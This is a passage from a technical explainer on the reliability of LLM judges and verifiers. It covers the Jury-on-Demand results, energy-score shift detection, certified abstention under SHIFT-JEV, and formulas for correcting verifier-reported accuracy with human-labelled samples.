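If three judges with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give scores of 5, 3 and 3, the reliability-weighted average is 7.8 / 2.0 = 3.9. A plain average would be 3.7.

The researchers tested the system on unfamiliar data by leaving one dataset at a time out of its training. The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical. The first three datasets test whether answers based on retrieved documents are relevant, and the others test whether summaries are faithful to their source.

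| Dataset left out | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Jury-on-Demand did best on six of the seven datasets, with an average lead of 0.04 over the fixed jury. Its average lead over the best single judge was only 0.01, but that comparison is demanding because nobody would know in advance which judge would be best on a new dataset. On SummEval, choosing judges made the results worse. The predictors had evidently learned patterns that didn't hold there, and the developer wouldn't have known this without human labels.

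The method also depends on at least one judge being reliable. In the researchers' analysis of its failures, even the best judges available tended to have low predicted reliability. All the judges they examined also got worse at checking whether answers were grounded in their sources as the answers grew longer, and choosing among them can't correct an error they all share.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions

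If no judge can be trusted on unfamiliar questions, it would help to recognise those questions and send them to a person. LeVine and colleagues, who translated texts and summaries to test a reward model, also tried to detect the translations from its scores. They used the energy score,

$$S = -\ln\left(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}\right),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two answers. The idea is that familiar inputs get higher rewards, so a high energy score suggests an unfamiliar one. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 give −2.2, while rewards of −2.0 and −3.5 give +1.8. The predicted preference is the same for both pairs.

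| What the researchers translated | AUROC for detecting it |
|---|---|
| Text only | 63.1% |
| Summaries only | 72.8% |
| Both | 77.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the method barely works for shifted questions. With the cut-off set to identify one group correctly 95% of the time, it misclassified about 71% of the other group when only the text or only the summaries had changed. One possible reason is that training depends only on the difference between two rewards, so it does little to set their overall level, and the energy score depends on that level.

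The model's own confidence is an unreliable substitute. It differed from the model's accuracy by an average of 14.5 points on the original English pairs, 20.0 when the summaries were in another language, and 10.8 when only the text was. Unfamiliar answers were therefore again the bigger problem. These results come from one reward model and a change of language, and a change of topic or difficulty might be easier or harder to detect.

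Even perfect detection of unfamiliar questions would not identify the wrong verdicts, because an evaluator can be right about an unfamiliar question and wrong about a familiar one. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each input was from familiar ones and used the distance to predict errors. It tested LLMs that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news story. This task differs from answer grading but has the same form as a verifier's choice between "correct" and "incorrect". Distance predicted errors hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50 for two sizes of Qwen3, while scores based on the model's uncertainty reached about 0.75 and 0.80.

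A simpler monitor compares the mix of the model's last 50 decisions with the usual mix. It caught 95% to 99% of one kind of shift that the other detectors missed, changes in how common each correct option was. A developer could monitor a verifier in a similar way by tracking the share of answers it accepts. A fall from 80% to 42.5% would raise an alarm, but the developer would still have to find out whether the questions, the answering model or the verifier had changed.

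### Abstaining when an error is likely

An evaluator can withhold its verdict when the risk of error is high. Let $r(x)$ be a risk score for input $x$ and $\tau$ a cut-off. The evaluator answers only when $r(x) \le \tau$, and the error rate among its answers is

$$R(\tau) = P(\text{wrong verdict} \mid r(x) \le \tau).$$

Saeed and colleagues choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee on its error rate. They use half of the labelled data to train the risk score and propose cut-offs, then test the cut-offs on the other half, from strictest to most lenient. A cut-off passes if they can conclude with 90% confidence that its error rate is below the target. They stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed. For a 10% target, 22 answered cases with no errors are enough to pass, or 38 with one error. For a 5% target, at least 45 cases with no errors are necessary.

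The guarantee assumes that the labelled data and the new inputs are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same source in no particular order. A shift breaks this assumption. The researchers say no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they counted how often the error rate exceeded the 10% target on nine shifted datasets, with three training runs each.

| Rule for abstaining | Qwen3-0.6B: target exceeded | Qwen3-0.6B: inputs answered | Qwen3-4B: target exceeded | Qwen3-4B: inputs answered |
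|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability, certified cut-off | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified cut-off | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV's score, with the stricter of two cut-offs for every input | 3 of 27 | 33% | 2 of 27 | 53% |

If the guarantee had held everywhere, the true error rate would have exceeded the target in at most 2.7 of 27 tests on average. The learned scores came close to this limit but left 40% to 67% of inputs unanswered. The last rule looks best, but the researchers found it only after analysing the results and say it needs confirmation. Its second cut-off comes from two extra datasets that serve as practice shifts. With a 5% target error rate, the full system answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% of them with the larger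 one.

Abstention works badly when a model is confidently wrong. On customer requests with 77 possible categories and on financial tweets, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of decisions wrong. In another test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, and the full system still answered about 60% of the cases.

### Correcting the score with a human-labelled sample

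A developer who needs only the share of correct answers, and not each verdict, can correct the total. Let $p$ be the share that the verifier reports. As before, $\theta$ is the true share, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Solving the earlier formula, $p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$, for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

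In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the verifier had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and it reported that 42.5% of the hard answers were correct. The formula recovers the true share:

$$\frac{0.425 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.225}{0.75} = 30\%.$$

In the second version of that example, specificity falls to 0.70 and the verifier reports 49.5%. A developer who still uses the error rates from the easy questions gets

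$$\frac{0.495 + 0.80 - 1}{0.75} = 39.3\%.$$

This is better than no correction but still 9.3 points too high. Labelling more answers to easy questions would only make the wrong figure look more precise. Using the specificity measured on the hard questions gives 0.195 / 0.65 = 30%, so the labelled sample has to come from the new questions.

The size of the sample determines how uncertain the result is. If the verifier grades $N$ answers, and people find $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers in a separate sample, the standard error is approximately

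$$SE = \frac{1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}.$$

The fraction in front makes a poor verifier hard to correct. With Llama-3.3-70B's error rates on olympiad proofs, the denominator would be about 0.98 + 0.10 − 1 = 0.08, so the fraction would multiply every sampling error by 12.5.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 hard answers, with a specificity of 0.70, and compares it with two other uses of the same random sample. The figures are 95% margins of error, in percentage points, around the true value of 30%.

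| Answers that people label | Human labels alone | Correction formula | Weighting accepted and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,600 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

Quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the margin. The formula does worse than ignoring the verifier and counting the human labels, because it uses the sample only to estimate error rates.

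The last column uses the sample more efficiently. People would find that about 57.6% of the accepted answers and 3.0% of the rejected ones are correct. The verifier accepted 49.5% of all the answers, so the estimate is

$$0.495 \times 57.6\% + 0.505 \times 3.0\% = 30\%.$$

This is closely related to prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many machine ones. With 100 labels, the verifier reduces the margin only from 9.0 to 7.2 points, because its verdicts on the hard questions are not very informative. All these margins hold only if the verdicts are independent, and they would be wider if several answers shared a question.

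The correction formula is more useful when a developer wants to measure the error rates once and apply them to many answering models, because the other two methods would need a new sample for each model. But this reuse is risky, because error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose model A is right 50% of the time and model B 45%, and the verifier's specificity is 0.80 for A but only 0.60 for B, whose mistakes are harder to spot. With a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, the verifier's results put A's accuracy at 57.5% and B's at 64.8%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% for A and 59.7% for B, so the weaker model appears almost 10 points better.

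*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify any use of shared error rates rather than treat it as the default. It also asks them to report the size of the labelled sample, the estimated sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and the sources of randomness those intervals cover.
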